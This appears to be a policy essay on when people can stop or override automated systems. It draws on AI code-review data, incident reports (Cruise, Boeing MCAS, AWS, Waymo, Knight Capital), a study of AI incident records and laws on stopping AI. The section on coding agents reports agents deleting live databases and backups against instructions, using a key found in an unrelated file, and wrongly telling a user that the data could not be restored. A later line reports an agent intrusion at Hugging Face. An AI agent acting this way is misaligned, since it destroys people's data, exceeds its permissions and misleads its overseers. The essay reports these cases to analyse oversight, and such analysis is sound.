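Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague can review before the change takes effect. Pull requests leave a record of who checked what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used these records to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

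He and colleagues calculated that, among the 564 developers with at least three active months, output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, so they compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose use had stayed the same. By this measure AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

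Pull requests across the company grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The queue model predicts growing delays unless reviewers check less, and the company mostly let machines take over the checking.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
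| A comment written by a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People were working at least as much as before. If these shares and the growth in volume refer to the same periods, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume three times as large. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

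AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same developer in the same month, so the decline affected both kinds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for public code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. It gives a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points between the review rates of AI-written and other changes, but the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. Review rates were much lower among people who run whole fleets of agents. Fewer than 30% of their changes had a formal review by another person, compared with about half in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes. How much work one person submits may therefore affect review rates more than whether a machine wrote it.

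The share can be lower still in open-source projects. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little or no previous stake in the code had these pull requests accepted faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI. The records can't show whether submitters carefully checked their own changes.

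Unreviewed changes would matter little if they were sound. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they had no data on defects or outages and say their measures could miss both. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, which makes this better evidence than a vendor's account of its own product. However, the study covers only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

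A steady reversal rate is weak evidence of steady quality when people are checking less, because developers reverse only the errors they notice. Suppose 2% of changes once contained a serious error and people noticed half of these errors, so they reversed 1% of changes. If the error rate then doubled to 4% and people noticed only a quarter of the errors, they would still reverse 1%. Uncaught errors would have risen from 1% of changes to 3%, and with three times as many changes, their number would have grown about ninefold. He and colleagues' data can't distinguish this case from one in which nothing got worse. To find out, the company could pick merged changes at random, including some that no person had reviewed, and pay independent engineers to examine them thoroughly.

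## Incident reports: harmful corrections, harmful halts and late stops

When an error does enough harm, somebody investigates it, and the report may give details that a company's averages leave out. A good report describes what the machine detected, what it did and how fast events moved. Readers can often work out from this what a different response would have done and when a person could have stepped in. Many of these reports come from the company responsible, so they are more convincing when a regulator, a city or an outside engineer has examined the same events.

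### A robotaxi that moved after stopping

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped, then pulled over with her still underneath.

Pulling over was a correction chosen by the software. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. In this case it mistook a frontal collision for a side collision, so it pulled over. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that an error in the car's map data also contributed, because the data did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane.

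*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by Koopman (2024), an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, combines the timings from two investigations that Cruise paid for:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because the trapped pedestrian is holding the car back |
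| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

Nobody could have prevented the pullover, because the car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second. It was already moving when the remote staff in Arizona connected. They had information the software lacked. One operator saw the pedestrian land on the hood and could hear the bumps, according to interview notes in the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. If the car had waited ten seconds, the staff would have had a chance to keep it stopped.

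Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind after any collision that a car detects. Waiting reduces the expected harm, because a car that blocks its lane for ten seconds does very little harm, while one that moves with a person underneath may kill them. The press had criticised Cruise for stranded cars that blocked traffic, which gave the company an incentive to clear the road, and Koopman suggests that this may have made its designers anxious to do so.

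The car finally stopped because its software detected that a wheel was slipping, a much simpler check than the one that had set it moving. Without that check, the pullover might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never recognised that a person was causing the slip, or identified her feet and lower legs, which one camera had in view throughout. The halt still worked because, like the loom's, it required only a sign that something was wrong.

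Cruise says that with its updated software the car would have stayed still. It also estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles in total, so by that estimate the chance of even one such collision was about 5% to 40%. A record without one would therefore have been weak evidence that the problem didn't exist.

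One of the two remote operators quoted in the notes declined to speak to Quinn Emanuel, and the other did not reply. Cruise redacted parts of the engineering review. Koopman advises readers to assume that both investigations present the company as favourably as possible.

### Software that repeated its correction

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a program called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

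On 29 October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots raised it again with switches on their control columns. A few seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again because the reading was still false. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading started the same cycle on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

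Boeing had limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser each time it activated, but not how many times it could activate. A limit on each correction doesn't limit the total movement unless the software also counts the corrections.

Although an aircraft can't halt in the air, its software can stop correcting. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They cut the power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed at their destination. Their flight is unusually good evidence of what would have happened if the corrections had stopped, although they had help from a third pilot in the cockpit.

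Someone who knew what was wrong on Flight 610 would therefore have had a decision window of several minutes. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, and the same false reading had set off other warnings that they also had to deal with. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise and counter the movement within a few seconds. In a 2020 report, the US House of Representatives' transportation committee revealed that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

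The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the stabiliser very hard to move by hand. They apparently restored the power so that they could move it with the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Cutting the power was the right response, but it had become much less effective within a few minutes.

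Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, it makes no correction and leaves the flying to the pilots. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

### Automation that deleted addresses in use

MCAS acted on a false reading. In the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025, a program acted on the result of an earlier check that was no longer correct.

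The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names of services on the internet into the numerical addresses that programs use to reach them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, automatically updates the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program regularly writes a new plan of where to send traffic. Three copies of a second program, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. They work independently so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

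On the night of 19 October, they interfered with each other in an unlikely sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its original check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor started a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan because of its age, although it was now in use.

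The deletion immediately removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in northern Virginia. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented all three Enactors from applying another plan, so the automation could not restore the addresses.

The clean-up was a false correction because it deleted a plan that the service still needed. If the program had left the plan in place and alerted an engineer, customers would have had an outdated list of addresses, which would probably have worked for most of them. A second check just before the overwrite could also have prevented the outage. Reid and colleagues recommend the same precaution for AI agents whose permission may have expired while they waited.

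The deletion needed no approval and took effect immediately, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, so nobody had a chance to stop it. Engineers traced the outage to the DNS records within 50 minutes and restored them all by 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the deletion.

Restoring the records set off a second failure. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a short lease on each one through DynamoDB. So many leases had expired during the outage that when the system tried to renew them all, attempts timed out and went back into the queue. The engineers had no procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

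A third failure followed from the backlog. Newly started servers were waiting for their network settings, and an automatic health check tested some of them before the settings arrived. Healthy machines failed the test, so the automation removed them from service, put them back when they passed, and then removed them again. This switching overloaded the health-check system. The resulting delays triggered a larger automatic response, which took more working machines out of service. The incident is a real example of interacting programs amplifying each other, in one of the world's largest computer networks.

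Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, the healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors stopped. The engineers had halted the correction rather than the service, much as the first Lion Air crew had. AWS does not explain why they took 2 hours and 44 minutes to do so. They may have hesitated because automatic removal protects customers when machines really fail. Customers went without that protection until the engineers switched it back on at 2:09 p.m.

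In a smaller failure that night, AWS's customer-support site locked out legitimate customers who wanted to report problems. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account database if the database failed to respond, but the database returned invalid responses, so the site did not bypass it.

Afterwards, AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove when health checks fail.

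### Cars that waited for confirmation

Waymo's robotaxis got into trouble in San Francisco two months later because they stopped and waited for a person, which the Cruise car had failed to do.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it was starting out, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed.

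Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission. It detected the first dark signals at about noon and says its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Waymo points out that many things besides dark signals can cause such a stop, including ordinary congestion.

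*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and others held up public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes.

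A car stopped at an intersection is in a safe state only if nobody needs the road. A single stopped car affects a small area, but hundreds that use the same rule can stop for the same reason and obstruct a whole district.

They can also overwhelm the people they ask. Waymo said at a city hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported. If all 70 had been on duty and free, and each check took a minute, they would have needed about 12 minutes to clear one request from each of the 829 cars. The simple queue model assumes that cases arrive independently, but a power cut makes many cars ask at the same time, so a team with spare capacity on an ordinary day can fall behind within minutes. Waymo acknowledged at the hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers to the emergency hotline, according to SFCTA, the county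 transportation authority. This delayed the people who most needed to move a stopped car.

Waymo could instead have let the cars treat every dark signal as a four-way stop without asking remote workers. Most of the crossings apparently went well, which suggests many of the checks were unnecessary. But some of the cars that asked may have had good reason to be unsure, and neither Waymo nor the city has published how often the remote workers said no. Without that figure, it's hard to judge how much the checks reduced risk.

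People had more time to intervene here than in any of the other cases. In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have problems. One sign of trouble came at 2:20 p.m., when firefighters responding to the fire that caused the power cut had to move a Waymo car out of their way. There had also been an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when the city's dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency without getting effective help.

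An earlier suspension would probably have helped, but it would not have cleared the streets at once, because cars still had to drive through dark intersections to reach a parking place or depot. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Stopping a fleet safely takes planning, as shutting down a chemical plant does.

Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in such requests. It can also mark an area as without power, so that cars there send fewer. This seems better than a general rule to send fewer requests, because their value depends on the situation. After a collision, a remote worker may see a person the software missed, and a wait of a few seconds does little harm. But when traffic lights are out all along a street, the worker often has little to add, and the wait may last many minutes.

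Both sides have an interest in how people interpret these figures, since Waymo wants to avoid new rules and the city wants access to more of the company's data. The city also admits that its count is incomplete because its staff were busy with the emergency, and that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

### Losses in minutes and a pause of seconds

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained the cause in a 2013 order. Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician forgot the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old, abandoned function, and on the eighth server it still did. The old function no longer registered when a customer's order had been filled, so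 it kept sending more orders. Knight's system made about 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

Staff had about an hour and a half to respond to the error before the market opened, but they didn't know it. Starting at about 8 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, the staff tried to fix the problem while the system kept running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which was reasonable to try on the morning of an update. But those servers still contained the old function and now activated it too, so the losses grew faster. The case is evidence against experimenting on a system that is losing $10 million a minute, but not against machine-chosen corrections in particular, because people chose this one. Disconnecting the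 servers from the market would have stopped new losses before anyone had diagnosed the fault, although Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had bought by mistake.

The advice to undo a change that seems to have caused trouble assumes that the earlier version is safe in present conditions. In this case, the old software had been harmless on the seven servers until customers' orders arrived with the reused setting.

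Two years earlier, on 6 May 2010, a machine had halted trading within seconds during the flash crash, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, an investment firm was using a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 index. The program adjusted its pace to the volume of trading but took no account of price or time. Fast automated traders bought and resold these contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

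At 2:45:28 p.m., after the price had fallen 1.7% in 15 seconds, the futures exchange's system detected that the next sales could push the price beyond a preset range and paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The regulators reported that selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The five-second pause may have helped by breaking the cycle between the programs. It can't have worked mainly by giving people time to think, because hardly anyone could have analysed the market that quickly. As with the trading halts of March 2020, nobody knows what the price would have done without the pause.

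Individual shares kept falling after the futures had steadied, and halts contributed to the damage. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were correct. Each pause protected the firm that made it but left the rest of the market with one fewer buyer. When many firms stopped buying at once, some sellers found almost nobody to trade with, and a few shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices. A market-wide pause, by contrast, stops buyers and sellers together.

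### Coding agents that deleted live systems

A trading program can repeat a mistake very quickly, but an AI coding agent with the right permissions can also do things a trading program wasn't written to do, such as deleting the database.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and "panicked". A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, and this agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live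 ones.

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, work on a problem in December 2025, and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The newspaper's sources said this interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the interruption affected only a tool for tracking spending in one region.

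These accounts are compatible, because the agent chose to delete the environment and its permissions allowed it to. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But an engineer who knew that customers were using the service might have looked for a smaller repair first, and neither account shows how likely that is. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review before changes to live systems, would guard against both kinds of mistake.

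In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, reported that a Cursor coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. He said the agent had run into a problem with a password or key while working on a test system. The agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume at the hosting company Railway that held the database and backups. Railway's chief executive blamed a customer's agent with a fully authorised key, and an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay before deletion. Railway later recovered the data and added the delay.

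Nobody can review a deletion that takes nine seconds unless the system requires confirmation first. The delay on Railway's other routes would have been enough, though, because Crane could have noticed the deletion and cancelled it. The same delay would have protected him equally well against a careless employee. The agent was working on a test system, so it could easily have stopped and reported the problem with the key, losing only some of Crane's time.

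All three accounts come from customers, companies or unnamed sources, and no independent investigator has published the full logs. These accounts are therefore less reliable evidence of what the software detected and why it acted than the reports on Cruise or Lion Air.

A defender can sometimes stop an agent without that information. Perez recounts that in July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were.

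### Mechanisms and rates

A single well-documented case can prove that a mechanism exists. The Amazon outage showed that independent copies of a program do not always make a system safer, because two of the copies together caused the failure. The evidence is strongest where the same fault led to two different responses, as it did on the two Lion Air flights. In other cases, what would have happened under a different response has to be reconstructed. Cruise could do this by rerunning its software on the recorded collision, but nobody can rerun the flash crash without the pause.

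Cases like these can't show whether corrections go wrong more often than halts, because people write reports about disasters. They rarely write one when software correctly replaces a failed address record or a car waits ten seconds for a remote worker. AWS's automation maintains hundreds of thousands of records, and the report on its failure doesn't include the number of faults it had repaired before. Harmful halts may be especially hard to find because, unlike false corrections, which usually leave visible damage, they may leave only a delay that nobody investigates unless it has a serious effect, such as blocking an ambulance.

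To calculate a failure rate, you need to count the occasions on which a failure could have happened and the failures that happened on those occasions. Waymo's 1,593 long stops and 7,000 dark signals don't show how often its cars got stuck at dark signals, because many of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals and the 7,000 are signals that the cars did cross. Cruise came closer to a real rate by searching its driving records and running simulations, but its estimate still spanned a factor of ten.

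## Incident counts, laws and engineering standards

Incident records can show whether anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm, who stops it, and what was missing if nobody did, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Perez examined these questions using the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms and near misses that a non-profit organisation has kept since 2020.

The copy Perez used, from May 2026, held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to write his classification rules. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. Perez registered a procedure for settling their disagreements before applying it to the whole set, but after looking at the disagreements in 200 incidents. He excluded 187 of the 1,400 because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

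### Who stops a harmful system

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. An apology, a lawsuit or a later patch did not count as a stop. The other 241 incidents ended in one of five ways:

- A company or other private body withdrew the system (76).
- A government agency ordered a stop (58).
- A court ordered a stop (41).
- A platform or cloud provider cut the system off (34).
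- A mechanism inside the system stopped it in real time (32).

The last of these, which is closest to what Toyoda's loom did, was the rarest. This is weak evidence against such mechanisms, because nobody has reason to report a machine that stops itself before doing harm. For the same reason, the 80% applies to reported incidents, not to AI systems in general.

The count also does not show how quickly each system was stopped. Perez classes the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX as a stop, although it came after the second crash. He gives it the same feasibility code as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay, which came within a day. A stop in his sense may therefore come long after the decision window has closed.

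### What was missing when nobody stopped it

The models also classified each incident without a stop by whether a stop would have been possible. Neither they nor Perez found one in which it was impossible. In 340 incidents, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but either the legal authority to require it or the technology to carry it out was missing.

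Perez uses COMPAS, a program American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, as his example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution had the job of suspending it. His example of missing technology is a security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall in 2016 because it could not detect the danger in time.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
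|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Across all four types, authority was missing in 80% of cases. This figure depends heavily on Perez's rule of classifying deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap. He chose this rule because the main things missing are a duty to remove the content and a way to enforce that duty across borders. But he also recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand, so the gap could equally be called technical. The rule appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 249 were counted as technical instead, the share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez tested a narrower change, which lowered it to 68%.

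This objection is weaker against the result for physical harm, because the rule favours classifying cases as missing authority, yet most physical cases were still classified as missing technology. It is less clear what the missing technology was. Eighteen of the 51 cases involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in connection with self-harm or medical advice, and these have little in common with a robot that can't detect a child.

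Perez also sorted the incidents by autonomy. He calls a system *agentic* if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, as a self-driving car does. Among agentic systems, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only five. Of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and six software agents. Six cases are too few to draw conclusions about coding agents or repair software, and the database copy predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

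Nevertheless, 32% of agentic systems were stopped, compared with 23% of systems that assist a human decision and 18% of less autonomous tools. The difference remained when Perez held the type of harm constant. He suggests that institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or that the machines may be more dangerous. Another plausible reason is that a robotaxi company controls its whole fleet and needs a permit, whereas nobody can recall a deepfake that thousands of people have copied.

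By subtraction, about 82 agentic incidents ended without a stop. Even for agentic systems, the most common problem was that somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it, which happened in about 47 of these incidents. New switches would not have helped in those cases unless they also prompted someone to act.

All these figures rest on judgments about stops that never happened. The two models' answers matched in 80% of incidents on what stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. If a company could have switched off its system but no law required it to, one reader will say that a stop was available, and another that nobody had the authority to compel it. The models' answers differed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. Perez counted a stop as available if none of his other rules settled the case.

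Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, choosing harder and more serious cases, and changed the classification of five. The models were least consistent in judging autonomy, so he settled the disputed cases himself and advises caution about the results.

### Four questions for a law on stopping

Perez argues that a law on stopping must specify what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts.

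A law can allow everyone to stop a machine without making it anyone's job. Anyone who sees a person in danger on an escalator, for example, may press the stop button. In February 2026, riders at a station in Massachusetts passed a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

An AI agent makes the first two questions much harder. Perez lists six places where people might interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. If the model's owner cuts the agent off, instructions it has already sent may still take effect. If the agent's user shuts down its program, somebody can restart it elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need.

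Perez then examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop, or to make stopping possible: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Of these, only the EU law, one Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or someone's right to use it. In California, for example, a provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content.

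Laws also differ on who may stop a system and on what evidence. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The EU requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend use if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk. The organisation judges this for itself, although the company that supplied the system usually knows more about it.

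None of the forty specifies who may approve a restart, or on what evidence. They also contain little about halts that do harm. A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Governments can also act outside the seven instruments in the survey. Perez left out laws that govern an older activity to which companies have added AI, such as driving. His own incident data include stops under such laws, among them California's 2021 suspension of Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit.

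General powers can affect more people than they target, though. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A power designed for stopping AI systems might have affected fewer people.

### A stop button with no time limit

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI used for tasks such as hiring and AI used as a safety component in certain products. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*).

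The article requires human approval only for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a reasonable aim, but awareness may not be enough. Many students in the life-support experiment followed a wrong diagnosis from an aid they knew was imperfect.

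Article 14 doesn't specify how much time an overseer must have. A system that can do irreversible harm within two seconds could have a working stop button that never prevents that harm. A regulator could object that the article requires *effective* oversight, in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy, and that this button provides none. That reading seems better, but a designer can't test a product against it without a minimum time for the overseer to act, which technical standards could set.

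The EU has postponed the duty, partly because of delays in preparing those standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

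The amendment also moves machinery into a group of products that have their own safety laws, which are to adopt similar requirements "in due course". A modern loom controlled by AI would therefore not have to meet Article 14 directly. The European Union also says that AI meant only for convenience, efficiency or automation is not a safety component, so most software that repairs online shops would probably fall outside the article, however much freedom it has to choose its repairs.

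### Time for operators in nuclear plants

*Item B-17*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a problem the agency took up in 1978. Existing nuclear reactors relied on operators to respond to certain faults. In some of them, after a pipe broke, operators had to switch the emergency cooling system by hand from injecting fresh water to recirculating water that had already passed through. The time they had depended on the size of the break. The agency wanted a time criterion that would determine, among other things, whether such actions had to be automatic.

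ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), an American industry standard, set minimum times that designers had to allow for operators to respond. A designer could rely on operators for a safety action only if they would have at least that long. Otherwise the plant needed automatic protection or a different design. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, from General Electric, describes the criteria as simple requirements for early design, with conservative margins.

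The initial period in which a reactor's safety analysis can't count on operator action varies between countries and kinds of accident, but 30 minutes is common. Suppose that period applies and a valve takes five minutes to open. If the valve must be open within 20 minutes, a machine has to open it. If it doesn't have to be open for an hour, the designer may leave it to the operators, because the analysis can count on them to have it open by 35 minutes. The operators may act sooner, but the plant must be safe even if they don't.

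Thirty minutes is much longer than most drivers need to take back control of a car, but plant operators must first work out what has gone wrong. A fixed time is easy to apply but may not suit a particular task. The current American standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time manual actions require. Calculating and validating the time is better than assuming it, especially if the operators tested are as tired and surprised as they would be in an accident.

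Before a plant runs, the nuclear rule requires designers to work out how much time people will have to decide and compare it with the time they need. The AI Act could require the same comparison. A supplier would state how soon each kind of action becomes irreversible and how long trained overseers take to respond. The supplier could not count overseers as a safeguard for any action that becomes irreversible before they can respond.

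This comparison would be harder to make for AI agents than for reactors. Nuclear designers work from an agreed list of accidents, whereas an agent that writes its own repairs can create situations nobody has listed. A supplier could still make the comparison for broad classes of action. For example, deleting data that has no backup leaves no time to intervene, so the supplier could never count on an overseer to stop it.

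### Seconds for drivers and none for traders

Rules for automated cars also set a time, but a much shorter one. United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. After such a system signals the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins stopping the car. It may begin immediately after a severe failure.

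Ten seconds is enough for most drivers, but Eriksson and Stanton's study showed that some need longer. The regulation gives the driver time to decide and makes the car act automatically if the driver hasn't responded by the end of it, so a late response doesn't leave the car uncontrolled.

The aim of that response is what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't continue. California requires driverless cars to be able to reach one without human help. But a car can still be dangerous while it is trying to reach that state or after it has stopped. The Cruise car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition when it dragged a pedestrian, and a car that waits at a dark intersection may be in one while it blocks an ambulance.

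Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers to check orders before they reach the market, so this safeguard does not depend on how fast a person can react. Under the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), a broker's controls must be designed to block orders that would take a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The SEC says the controls must also reject orders that exceed set limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

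Suppose a customer's limit is $5 million and a faulty program sends ten orders a second, each worth $100,000. The control blocks the program's orders after five seconds, before anyone has noticed the fault. Each blocked order is a small halt, since a person decides what to do next. A block can also do harm by leaving the customer exposed if they needed the next order to offset an earlier risk.

The SEC's rule gives the broker "direct and exclusive" control over these safeguards, so a customer can't loosen the limits on its own trading. Surveillance staff must also receive reports of completed trades immediately, so people still supervise the trading, but they are not the first safeguard.

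A limit works only if the firm sets it sensibly and applies it to every route into the market. The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital's software ran out of control in 2012, and the SEC penalised the firm for inadequate controls. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, still reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms can't document a yearly review of their controls, in some cases because they have no inventory of them.

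### Rules about the correction itself

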